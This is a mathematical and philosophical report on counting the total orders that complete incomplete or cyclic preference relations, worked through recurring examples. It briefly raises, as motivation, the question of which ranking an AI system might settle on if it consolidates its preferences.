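# Counting the coherent completions of incomplete or cyclic preferences

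## Incomplete and cyclic preferences, and what it means to complete them

A preference relation is a list of comparisons of the form "the agent prefers *x* to *y*", over a fixed set of options. The agent may be a person, a committee or a machine. Economists and decision theorists mostly work with agents whose comparisons form a single ranking from best to worst, since such an agent has a best option on any finite menu. But many preference relations don't form a single ranking. Some are incomplete, meaning that the agent ranks some pairs of options and has no preference between others. Some are cyclic, as when the agent prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If an agent of either sort nevertheless comes to act on one complete ranking, how many different rankings could that be?

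People ask this about artificial intelligence because several authors expect capable AI systems to remove gaps and cycles from their preferences, a process this report calls consolidation. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign higher numbers to preferred options. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the argument that an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that behave as if they maximise one objective. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit itself to a more complete set, or to modify itself to have one. These arguments leave open which complete ranking the system ends with,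 and Wentworth and Lorell write that in the more complex cases they have not established how the possible completions would be distributed. One can count the possible completions without first deciding whether consolidation will happen.

### Rankings and gaps

A ranking, or total order, is transitive and complete. Transitive means that if *x* is above *y* and *y* is above *z*, then *x* is above *z*. Complete means that of any two distinct options, one is above the other. A ranking can be written as a string with the best option first. Three options have six total orders, *abc*, *acb*, *bac*, *bca*, *cab* and *cba*, and five options have 120.

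The usual measure of distance between two rankings of the same options is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of options that the rankings place in opposite order. The rankings *abc* and *acb* disagree only about *b* and *c*, so their distance is 1, while *abc* and *cba* disagree about all three pairs, so their distance is 3. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one ranking into the other.

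Now take someone choosing among five jobs. Options *a*, *b* and *c* are posts in a law firm, and *d* and *e* are posts in an orchestra. She prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and she prefers *d* to *e*. Between any legal post and any musical one she has no preference at all. This is the first of two examples that will recur throughout, and its name will be GAP:

GAP: *a* above *b* above *c*; *d* above *e*; nothing across the two groups.

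GAP is a partial order, which is a strict preference relation that is transitive and free of cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. Transitivity puts *a* above *c* as well, so GAP ranks four of the ten pairs that five options form. The other six are incomparable pairs, in which neither option is above the other. Ten of the 120 total orders keep all four comparisons. Two of these, *abcde* and *deabc*, disagree about all six incomparable pairs, so their distance is 6, the largest possible between two total orders compatible with GAP.

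### Having no preference and being indifferent

Lacking a preference between two options does not mean judging them equally good. If it did, GAP would have ties instead of gaps, and there would be nothing to complete.

The standard test is to improve one of the options slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to the legal career, however small, would make it the better one. Raz thought it clear that a slightly better legal career need not be better than the musical one. So the two careers were not equal to begin with. Ruth Chang later named this the Small Improvement Argument. The idea is older for preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in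 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

GAP contains a small-improvement test. The job-seeker prefers post *a* to *b*, but has no preference between *a* and *d* or between *b* and *d*. If "no preference" meant equality, *a* and *b* would both equal *d* and therefore each other, which contradicts her preference for *a* over *b*.

Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with two people who must share a pizza, where each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and mushroom or between anchovy and pepperoni. Giving equal numbers to every unranked pair would force pepperoni and mushroom to be equal too. Their general condition is that ties cannot represent the gaps whenever an agent prefers one option to another but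 has no preference between either of them and some third option. Where no such trio exists, ties can represent the gaps, and an observer cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether the agent is indifferent or finds the options incomparable. Only adding a new option, such as an improved version of an old one, could settle it.

Whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has no preference that relates them depends on the agent, not on the goods. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Apples and oranges differ in kind for everybody, but one shopper may be indifferent between the bundles while another has no preference that relates them. The paper also points out that the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers preferences from observed purchases, cannot represent the second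 shopper because it assumes that preferences are complete.

Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. Some think that one career is better or that the two are equal, and that we just don't know which. Others say that one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers, but that vagueness makes it indeterminate which one. Chang accepts that none of the three holds and concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

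The first of these doubts has some force. In a familiar puzzle, a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, the first without sugar and each later one with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sugar can't tell neighbouring cups apart, though she easily tells the first from the last. Suppose she notices only differences of 100 grains or more. She then prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 120 grains, but has no preference between the cup with 60 grains and either of the others. GAP has the same pattern. Yet the drinker's preferences come from a single scale on which less sugar is better, and she would rank all three cups if she could taste smaller differences. So the small-improvement test shows that "no preference" is not a tie, but it doesn't rule out an underlying complete ranking.

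The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps by whether an agent could close them. Some have exactly one resolution, which the agent would find with more knowledge or reflection, as with the coffee. Some have several, and then it is undetermined how the agent would extend the relation. Others have none. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and further thought may not help. The number of completions is the same in all three cases, because it depends only on which rankings the stated comparisons allow, not on whether the agent would discover one of them, pick one arbitrarily, or refuse to pick. GAP as stated has ten completions, but that count doesn't settle which ranking the job-seeker would hold after a year in each profession, if there is one.

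The total orders in these counts have no ties. If an agent is indifferent between two options, meaning that any improvement to either would make the agent prefer it, one can merge the two into a single option before counting.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The second example has three options and no gaps:

CYCLE: *a* above *b*; *b* above *c*; *c* above *a*.

Suppose an agent ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Each comparison is coherent on its own, but together they violate transitivity. The first two require *a* to rank above *c*, which contradicts the third, so no total order can contain all three.

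Ordinary judgments can produce cycles like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives an example, due to Schumm, in which a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because she likes its red ball more and likes the green and blue balls equally. She prefers the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, with the other colours seeming equal to her each time. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. As in the coffee example, her judgments of equality are not transitive. The blue balls in the first and second boxes seem equal to her, and so do those in the second and third, but she can tell the first from the third.

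A group's majority preference can be cyclic even when every member's preferences are consistent. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) begins with the oldest case, which Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank the options *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Two of the three put *a* above *b*, two put *b* above *c*, and two put *c* above *a*, so the majority preference forms a cycle.

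A tournament is a relation that ranks every pair of options exactly one way, with cycles allowed. The name comes from round-robin sporting events without draws. CYCLE and all total orders are tournaments, but GAP is not, because it leaves six pairs unranked. Three options give eight tournaments, since each of the three pairs can go either way. Six are total orders, and the other two are CYCLE and its reverse.

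Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan note that a tournament of any size is a total order exactly when it contains no circle of three. So if an agent ranks every pair and its preferences are inconsistent anywhere, they contain a copy of CYCLE. This can fail when the agent leaves some pairs unranked. If an agent puts *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, *c* above *d* and *d* above *a*, and has no preference between *a* and *c* or between *b* and *d*, then the only circle runs through all four options.

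### One definition for both cases

Completing GAP means adding comparisons, while completing CYCLE means giving some up. A single definition covers both. Say that a ranking contradicts a comparison when it puts the two options the other way round. Then:

A coherent completion of a preference relation is a total order that contradicts as few of the relation's comparisons as any total order can.

GAP can be completed without reversing any preferences, so its coherent completions are the rankings that keep them all. *abcde* is one, and so is *dabec*, which mixes the musical posts with the legal ones. *bacde* is not, because it reverses the preference for *a* over *b*.

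Any ranking must contradict at least one comparison in every circle, because a ranking has a first and a last item and so cannot form a circle itself. A coherent completion of CYCLE contradicts only one. The ranking *abc* qualifies because it gives up only *c* above *a*, whereas *cba* gives up both *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. CYCLE has three coherent completions, which are the same rankings that Condorcet's voters held. The same rule applies to a relation with both a circle and gaps. Its coherent completions break the circle by contradicting as few comparisons as possible, and fill the gaps in any way that adds no further contradiction.

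The definition applies to the comparisons as the agent holds them, before anyone infers others from them by transitivity. This makes no difference for GAP, because a ranking that keeps *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* also keeps *a* above *c*. It matters for CYCLE, because chaining the three comparisons together would put every option above every other and above itself, leaving nothing sensible to count.

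The standard is established for tournaments. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, describes the Slater rule for elections, which reverses the fewest pairwise results needed to turn the tournament into a total order and declares the top candidate the winner. *An updated survey on the linear ordering problem* (2010), by Irène Charon and Olivier Hudry, covers the wider problem of finding a total order at minimum distance from a tournament, whose comparisons may be weighted.

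Still, giving up as few comparisons as possible is a choice of standard, and the idea of a preference doesn't require it. This standard treats all comparisons alike. If the ornament buyer cares a lot about the red and green balls and hardly at all about the blue, it would be natural for her to give up the third comparison, but the standard still leaves her three rankings to choose from. A more cautious standard would discard every comparison in the circle, on the grounds that the agent has shown them all to be unreliable, and then all six rankings of the three boxes would be open. An agent that revises its own preferences also might not give up as little as it could. The number of completions for a cyclic relation therefore depends on the standard as well as the preferences, and the standard needs testing on larger circles and on comparisons of unequal strength. GAP doesn't have this difficulty,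 because a ranking that keeps every comparison gives up nothing by any standard.

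## When a preference relation can be completed without changing it

All ten completions of GAP keep all of the job-seeker's preferences, while each completion of CYCLE drops one. A linear extension of a partial order is a total order that keeps all of its comparisons. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order, not just GAP, has at least one. He added that Stefan Banach, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Alfred Tarski had already proved this but not published it.

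### Filling one gap at a time

When there are finitely many options, the proof also gives a procedure for completing the relation. Each step takes any incomparable pair, *x* and *y*, and puts *x* above *y*. To keep the relation transitive, the step adds every comparison "*u* above *v*" in which *u* is *x* or something above *x*, and *v* is *y* or something below *y*.

The result is still transitive. Suppose it puts *u* above *v* and *v* above *w*.

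- If both comparisons are old, *u* was above *w* already.
- If only the second is new, then *v* is *x* or something above *x*. So *u* is above *x*, and the step has put *u* above *w*. The case where only the first is new works the same way.
- If both are new, then *v* is at or below *y* (from the first) and at or above *x* (from the second). But then *y* was above *x* all along, and the pair was never incomparable. So this case can't occur.

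The enlarged relation also has no cycles. In a transitive relation, a cycle would put some option above itself. No old comparison does that, and a new one could do it only if the option were both at or above *x* and at or below *y*, which again would mean that *y* was already above *x*. The enlarged relation is therefore a partial order with at least one fewer gap. A set of *n* options has only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so repeating the step eventually leaves no gaps, and a partial order without gaps is a total order.

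The number of gaps is only an upper limit on the number of decisions an agent has to make, because one decision can fill several gaps. In GAP, suppose the job-seeker first puts *d* above *b*. Since *b* is above *c*, this also puts *d* above *c*, and four of the six gaps remain. She then puts *e* above *b*, and so above *c*. Finally she puts *a* above *e*, and then *a* above *d*. Her ranking is *adebc*, and four decisions have filled six gaps. If she had started by putting *c* above *d*, that decision alone would have filled all six, because *a* and *b* are above *c* and *e* is below *d*. She could also have needed six decisions, if she had made them in the order *a* above *e*, *d* above *c*, *b* above *e*, *d* above *b*, *a* above *d*, *c* above *e*.

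She needs to work out what each decision implies before making the next. If she treated the six gaps as separate questions, she might put *d* above *b* one day and *c* above *d* the next. Either decision would be fine alone, but she already prefers *b* to *c*, so together they would create a cycle of *b*, *c* and *d*.

### Infinitely many options

With infinitely many options, the procedure may never finish, so the proof needs another idea. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, give a version that allows ties. For strict preferences, the proof starts with all the partial orders that contain the agent's own. Take any family of these orders in which, for every two members, one contains the other. The union of the family is also a partial order. Any two comparisons in the union appear together in some member, and since that member is transitive, the union is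 too. No member puts an option above itself, so the union doesn't either.

Every such family has an upper bound in the collection, namely its union. So by Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, the collection has a maximal member, which no other member properly contains. A maximal partial order can't have a gap, because the one-gap step would produce a larger partial order, so it is a total order.

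Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician pick one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets without giving a rule. For this reason, *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) describes the theorem as "not constructive", meaning that it establishes that a completion exists without producing one. Any proof of the theorem must rely on some form of the axiom of choice. Suppose an agent has no preferences among the elements of infinitely many non-empty finite sets. A completion would rank all the elements, and would therefore pick a top element from every set. The other usual axioms of set theory don't guarantee that this is possible.

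In practice, this doesn't matter to an agent with finitely many options. It also matters little if the options can be put in an endless list, as all finite sentences can. The agent can then work through the pairs in order, filling in those that are still open, and it reaches any given pair after finitely many steps, provided it can tell which pairs its earlier decisions have settled. If the set of options is too large to list, the agent needs a rule for ranking them, and Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't supply one. Even with a rule, the resulting order may have no utility function.

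There is a further limit. The theorem preserves the agent's comparisons, but not necessarily the principles behind them. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) discusses an argument by Askell (2018) about worlds with infinitely many people, each of whom has a welfare of either 1 or 0. Suppose that an agent accepts two principles:

- A world is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
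- It doesn't matter who is who, so renaming the people in the same way in both worlds never changes which world is better.

Let *A* and *B* be two infinite lists of people with no one in common. In world *w* exactly the people in *A* have welfare 1, and in world *v* exactly the people in *B* do. World *w*⁻ is like *w* except that one member of *A* has welfare 0. By the first principle, *w* is better than *w*⁻. But exchanging the names of the two groups swaps *w* and *v*, so neither can be better than the other, and a complete ranking must make them equal. *A* with one person removed still matches *B* one to one, so *w*⁻ and *v* must be equal for the same reason. Then *w* and *w*⁻ are equal, which contradicts *w* being better.

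This has the same structure as the small-improvement test, with *v* in place of the musical career. It is consistent with Szpilrajn's theorem, because the comparisons that follow from the two principles do have completions. But every completion breaks the second principle by favouring some people over others, so an agent that cares about that principle as well as the comparisons has to leave its preferences incomplete.

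Continuity can fail in a similar way. In *Upper Semicontinuous Extensions of Binary Relations*, Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002) ask when a completion can avoid sudden jumps, so that an option better than *y* is also better than everything close enough to *y*. In their example the options are the numbers between 0 and 4. The agent prefers 1 to every other number below 3, is indifferent between 1 and each number above 3, and is indifferent between 2 and 3. These preferences have no jumps, and they have completions. But because 1 is better than 2, and 2 is exactly as good as 3, every completion has a jump at 3, with 1 better than 3 but only as good as any number above 3. A jump-free relation that is purely strict and has no cycles always has a jump-free completion. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) covers completions that are convex (roughly, that favour mixtures over extremes). It takes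 a condition that Scapparone found for strict relations in 1999 and generalises it to relations with indifference.

### Logic never closes a gap

The one-gap step put *x* above *y*, but putting *y* above *x* would have worked equally well. So for every incomparable pair, there are two linear extensions that rank it in opposite ways. *On extension of partial orders to total preorders with prescribed symmetric part* (Akopian and Gorokhovik, 2011) includes this fact in its statement of Szpilrajn's theorem. *Partially Ordered Sets* (Dushnik and Miller, 1941) uses it to prove that a partial order is the intersection of its linear extensions, meaning the set of comparisons they all share. All the extensions share the agent's own comparisons by definition, and they share no others because at least two of them disagree on any pair the agent left unranked.

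I think this is the most important consequence for anyone who hopes that coherence will reveal what an agent "really" prefers.

The job-seeker's stated preferences don't imply by transitivity that *a* ranks above *d*, so not every completion of GAP ranks them that way, and coherence doesn't force that ranking. Closing the gap takes something beyond coherence and those preferences, such as a new experience, further reflection, a default rule or a coin toss.

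This freedom extends to whole groups of options. Bossert and Suzumura present a 1951 lemma of Kenneth Arrow's showing that if an agent has no preference between any two members of a group, any ordering of that group is compatible with the agent's other preferences. But when existing preferences link several gaps, the agent can't always fill each one independently. The job-seeker may rank *b* and *d* either way, and *c* and *d* either way, but she can't put *d* above *b* and also *c* above *d*.

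Allowing ties doesn't change the main result. In *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, Bossert (1999) gives a short proof that a transitive relation with ties is the intersection of its complete orderings, a result he credits to Donaldson and Weymark. He merges the tied options, applies Dushnik and Miller's theorem to the merged ones, and then separates them again. An agent could also fill gaps with new ties, but not every set of ties is possible. The job-seeker could declare *a* equal to *d* and *b* equal to *e*. She couldn't declare *a* equal to *e* and *b* equal to *d*, because *a* is above *b* and *d* is above *e*, so these ties would create a cycle that puts *a* above itself. Akopian and Gorokhovik prove that, in general, a set of ties is possible exactly when combining it with the strict preferences creates no such cycle.

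### How many rankings describe the gaps

Recovering a partial order rarely requires all its linear extensions. Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of total orders whose intersection is that partial order, so a total order has dimension one.

GAP has dimension two. One ranking isn't enough, since a single ranking has no gaps. The rankings *abcde* and *deabc* are enough, because they disagree about all six gaps. No other pair works. For example, a partner for *dabec* would have to reverse its order on every gap, and so put *a* above *d* and *e* above *a*. It would also have to keep *d* above *e*, which creates a cycle. The same is true of any other ranking that mixes the two professions.

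Dushnik and Miller show that a partial order has dimension at most two exactly when a second partial order can rank all the pairs the first leaves unranked, and no others. For GAP, the second order puts every legal post above every musical one. Adding it to GAP gives *abcde*, and adding its reverse gives *deabc*.

One can read the dimension as the number of single-minded advisers whose unanimous judgments would reproduce the agent's preferences. One of the job-seeker's two advisers would rank law first, and the other would rank music first. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the two people in a couple sharing a pizza take the place of these imagined advisers.

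Some preferences need more advisers. Suppose a job can offer high pay, short hours and a good location, and consider the three jobs that offer exactly one of these and the three that offer exactly two. Someone prefers one job to another only if it offers everything the other does and more. She then has no preference between the job with pay alone and the job with hours and location, so at least one adviser must put pay alone on top in that comparison. Corresponding comparisons exist for hours alone and for location alone. No adviser can favour the single advantage in two of them. If pay alone beats hours and location, and hours alone beats pay and location, then:

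pay and location > pay > hours and location > hours > pay and location,

which is a circle. So she needs three advisers, and three are enough, one for each advantage. Dushnik and Miller use the same construction, in terms of sets, to show that partial orders of every dimension exist.

A preference relation can have a low dimension and still have many completions. For an agent with no preferences among five options, all 120 rankings are completions, but the dimension is also two, because any ranking and its reverse agree on no pair of options.

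### Preferences that are not transitive

So far the original relation has been transitive. Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 exactly how far one can relax this requirement. He calls a relation consistent if no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, where "at least as good as" means either strict preference or indifference. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a relation is consistent if and only if it extends to a complete, transitive ordering that keeps every strict preference strict.

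Suzumura's consistency condition is necessary because an ordering that kept every comparison in a cycle with a strict link would rank some option strictly above itself. The condition is also sufficient. Adding every comparison that follows by chaining the existing ones makes the relation transitive, and consistency ensures that this doesn't turn any strict preference into a tie. The new relation then has a completion by the version of Szpilrajn's theorem that allows ties. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) shows that a relation is consistent exactly when every strict preference remains strict after chaining. Zeller and Stevens (2025) verified both Szpilrajn's theorem and Suzumura's condition by computer in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*.

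A purely strict preference relation is consistent exactly when it has no cycles, so CYCLE is inconsistent. Suppose instead that an agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* but has never compared *a* with *c*. This relation is consistent, although it isn't transitive. Chaining the two preferences puts *a* above *c*, so *abc* is the only completion.

It is easy to check by hand whether a finite list of strict preferences can be completed. We can find an option with nothing above it, put it first, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a finite relation without strict cycles always has such an option. If we start anywhere and keep moving to a better option, no option can come up twice, so we eventually reach one with nothing above it. With CYCLE, the procedure fails at the first step because every option has another above it.

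The coffee drinker is a harder case. She prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 120 grains of sugar, and can't tell the 60-grain cup from either. If her failure to tell them apart is a gap in her preferences, they form a partial order, which she can complete. If it is indifference, the 120-grain cup is as good as the 60-grain cup, which is as good as the unsweetened one, which is strictly better than the 120-grain cup. That cycle contains a strict preference, so no complete ordering fits. Her strict preferences are transitive and the same in both cases, so whether she can complete her preferences without changing them depends on whether "no preference" means a gap or indifference.

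Bossert and Suzumura also connect consistency with the money pump, the trading argument against circular preferences. They assume that an agent accepts any swap that leaves it at least as well off. An indifferent coffee drinker would then swap the unsweetened cup for the 60-grain cup, swap that for the 120-grain cup, and pay to get the first cup back, so one strict preference in the cycle is enough to exploit her. She could protect herself by refusing swaps that don't improve her position. That rule wouldn't protect an agent with the preferences in CYCLE, because it regards every swap as an improvement.

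### Why a cycle is different

A cycle remains in any relation that contains it, so adding comparisons can never remove one.

Transitivity determines which preferences an agent must add when it draws out the consequences of those it has, but no similar rule determines which it must give up. Bossert and Suzumura make this point about turning strict preferences into indifference. To remove strict cycles from a relation, an agent must weaken at least one strict preference in each cycle, but it can weaken any one of them. The unique smallest way to make CYCLE consistent by adding comparisons is to declare all three options equally good. This isn't arbitrary, but the agent loses every strict preference it had.

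Suppose the job-seeker comes to prefer *c* to *a*, while still preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *d* to *e*. Her preferences among the legal posts now form a cycle, which no ranking of the musical posts against the legal ones can remove. She has to give up one of those three preferences, and then she can keep all the others and fill the six gaps as before.

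## Counting the total orders that extend a partial order

GAP leaves six pairs of jobs unranked. Each pair could go either way, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only ten of these form a ranking. The law posts must appear in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and *d* must come before *e*, so the only open question is which two of the five places the orchestra posts take. There are ten ways to pick two places out of five:

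*deabc*, *daebc*, *dabec*, *dabce*, *adebc*, *adbec*, *adbce*, *abdec*, *abdce*, *abcde*.

Each of the other 54 combinations contains a cycle. Mathematicians write *e*(*P*) for the number of linear extensions of a partial order *P*, so *e*(GAP) = 10. Five options have 5! = 120 rankings in all.

A new comparison shortens the list. If the job-seeker decides that *a* is better than *d*, only the last six rankings remain, and if she decides the opposite, only the first four remain. The two numbers add up to ten because every completion ranks the pair one way or the other. Some decisions remove many more completions, such as putting *c* above *d*, which leaves only *abcde*.

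The number of gaps is a poor guide to the number of completions. All of these have six gaps:

- a ranked list of six options, plus a seventh that the agent hasn't compared with any of them: 7 completions
- GAP: 10 completions
- four options with no preferences among them, all above a fifth: 24 completions
- six pairs stacked on top of one another, with no preference inside each pair: 64 completions

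The stacked pairs reach 64 because filling one gap never affects another. In their survey *Linear extensions of finite posets*, Chan and Pak (2023) give 2 to the power of the number of gaps as a general upper bound. They also report that the count depends only on which pairs the partial order ranks, not which item in each pair ranks higher. Two agents with opposite tastes but the same gaps therefore have the same number of completions, and an agent that ranks all the same pairs and some others has fewer.

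### Formulas for the easy cases

If an agent ranks nothing, every ranking is a completion, and *n* options have *n*! of them. For ten options that is 3,628,800.

If the options form separate ranked lists, with no preferences between the lists, the count is *n*! divided by the product of the factorials of the lists' lengths. For GAP this is 5!/(3! × 2!) = 10. We divide because only one of the 3! orders of the law posts, and only one of the 2! orders of the orchestra posts, is acceptable. Three professions with three ranked posts each would have 9!/(3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 completions.

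If the separate groups have gaps of their own, the total is the number of ways to share out the places multiplied by the number of completions of each group. If the groups are stacked instead, with everything in one group above everything in the next, each group's places are fixed, so the total is just the product of the groups' completions. Suppose the job-seeker adds two fallback jobs that she ranks below all five posts but not against each other. She now has 10 × 2 = 20 completions. If she then hears of an eighth job that she can't compare with any of the others, it can go in any of eight places in each of those 20 orders, so she has 160.

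Chan and Pak give both rules, which are enough for any partial order that one can build up from single options by placing groups side by side or stacking them. Egas Santander, Santoro and Smith (2026), in *Linear extensions and directed clique counts via modular partitions*, extend the formulas to some more complicated arrangements of groups. (The lemma in which they restate the two basic rules has them the wrong way round, which would give GAP one completion.)

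There is another formula for forests, which are partial orders in which every option has at most one option directly above it. For each option, count the option itself and everything below it. This number is the option's hook. Then:

*e*(*P*) = *n*! divided by the product of all the hooks.

In GAP the hooks of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* have sizes 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The product of these sizes is 12, so GAP has 120/12 = 10 completions. The formula works because a random ranking is a completion exactly when each option comes first among the options in its hook. An option whose hook has size 3 comes first with probability 1/3, and in a forest these events are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

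The smallest partial order that none of these formulas covers has four options. Mathematicians call it N because of the shape of its diagram:

N: *p* above *r*; *q* above *r*; *q* above *s*; nothing else.

The partial order in which *p* comes before *r*, and *q* comes before both *r* and *s*, has five completions: *pqrs*, *pqsr*, *qprs*, *qpsr* and *qspr*. The hook formula gives only 24/(2 × 3) = 4. Anders Björner and Michelle Wachs proved that the formula undercounts for every partial order that isn't a forest, so it still provides a lower bound.

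*Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) derives from this a bound that needs only the share of pairs the agent has ranked. If that share is *δ*, the average hook is *h* = 1 + *δ*(*n* − 1)/2, and there are at least *n*!/*h*ⁿ completions. For GAP, *δ* is 0.4 and *h* is 1.8, so the bound is 6.4, while the true count is 10. For an agent that has ranked half the pairs among 50 options, the bound is more than 230 million. With any fixed share below about 74%, the bound grows exponentially with the number of options, so an agent can rank most pairs and still be very far from a single ranking.

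### Completions with ties

Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b* and has no preference involving *c*. There are three completions without ties, *abc*, *acb* and *cab*. If the agent may also declare options equally good, it can make *c* equal to *a* or equal to *b*, which brings the total to five. It can't make *c* equal to both, because then *a* and *b* would be equal, contradicting the preference for *a* over *b*.

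GAP has 25 completions when ties are allowed. Ten have no ties, twelve have one and three have two. Allowing ties raises the count more when the agent has fewer preferences. Five options with no preferences among them have 120 rankings without ties and 541 when ties are allowed. All the counts below exclude ties.

### Bundles of goods

Economists often assume that more is better. Suppose an agent chooses among bundles that contain at most one of each good. It prefers one bundle to another exactly when the first contains everything in the second and something else. So it doesn't rank an apple against an orange, or an apple and a pear against an orange.

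With two goods, there are four bundles. The full bundle comes first and the empty one last, and the two single goods can go in either order, so there are two completions.

With three goods, six bundles lie between the full one and the empty one. They have the same structure as the six jobs in the previous section, which offered one or two of high pay, short hours and a good location. If all the two-advantage jobs come before all the one-advantage jobs, there are 3! × 3! = 36 rankings. Otherwise some one-advantage job, say the pay-only job, ranks above a two-advantage job. It must rank below both two-advantage jobs that include pay, so it ranks above the job with hours and location. The hours-only and location-only jobs then come last. There are three choices for the single advantage, two orders for the top two jobs and two for the last two, which makes 12 more rankings and 48 in all.

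Brouwer and Christensen (2017) published the counts for up to seven goods, and were the first to compute the count for seven, in *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions*.

| Goods | Bundles | All rankings of the bundles | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1,680,384 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
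| 6 | 64 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁵³ |
| 7 | 128 | 3.9 × 10²¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10¹³⁷ |

With four goods, "more is better" determines the order of 65 of the 120 pairs of bundles. This rules out all but about one in 12 million rankings of the bundles, leaving 1.7 million.

There are good estimates for larger numbers of goods. Let *t* be the number of goods, *N* = 2ᵗ the number of bundles, and *M* the number of bundles of the most common size, which is half the goods. If we write down a completion one bundle at a time, the bundles that could come next are always unranked against each other. There are never more than *M* of them, so there are at most *M* to the power *N* completions. Counting only the completions that put larger bundles before smaller ones gives a lower bound. These are easy to count because bundles of the same size can go in any order.

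Brightwell and Tetali (2003) proved in *The Number of Linear Extensions of the Boolean Lattice* that the lower bound is close to the true count on a logarithmic scale. Their result implies that when *t* is large, an agent writing down a completion has a geometric mean of about 0.22*M* options per step. The figure converges slowly and is still 0.34*M* for seven goods.

Brightwell and Tetali take this to support the intuition that a typical completion puts most bundles of one size before most bundles of the next size down. The word "most" is needed because rankings strictly by size make up 75% of the completions for three goods, 25% for four and only about 1% for five.

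### Counting one place at a time

There is a general method that works for every partial order. Call a set of options an initial segment if it could be the top part of some completion. This means that whenever the set contains an option, it also contains everything above that option. Let *F*(*I*) be the number of acceptable ways to order an initial segment *I*. The last option in such an order must be one with nothing below it in *I*, and removing it leaves a smaller initial segment. So:

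*F*(empty set) = 1, and *F*(*I*) = the sum of *F*(*I* minus *x*) over every *x* in *I* that could come last.

An initial segment of GAP consists of the first few law posts and the first few orchestra posts, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 of them. Each entry in this table is the value of *F* for one segment:

| | No law posts | *a* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No orchestra posts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
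| *d* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *d*, *e* | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Each entry is the sum of the one to its left and the one above it. The 10 in the corner, for instance, is 6 orders that end in *c* plus 4 that end in *e*.

The method also handles cases that the formulas don't. Suppose the job-seeker puts *d* above *b*, which creates a copy of N inside GAP. The sets {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} are no longer initial segments, because they contain *b* without *d*. Removing those two entries changes the second row to 1, 2, 2, 2 and the third to 1, 3, 5, 7, so she has seven completions left.

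The method takes far less work than listing the completions, because it needs only one number for each initial segment. With 20 options there are at most 2²⁰ segments, about a million, while there may be as many as 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ completions. If the agent's gaps are limited, there are even fewer segments. Oka (2026), in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n*, notes that if no more than *w* options are all unranked against each other, there are at most (*n*/*w* + 1)ʷ initial segments. With 50 options and *w* = 3, the limit is about 5,500 segments.

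Brouwer and Christensen used the same recursion for bundles, but did only one calculation for each group of segments that differ only in the names of the goods, since renaming the goods doesn't change the count. For seven goods, this reduces about 2.4 trillion segments to 490 million, and the computation took under two and a half hours on a desktop computer. For eight goods, more than 10¹⁸ segments would still remain.

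### Why no fast method is likely

In the worst case, the number of initial segments doubles with each new option. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete, which is a strong reason to think that no method can be fast on every partial order.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check whether a proposed solution is correct. One example is counting the ways to assign "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

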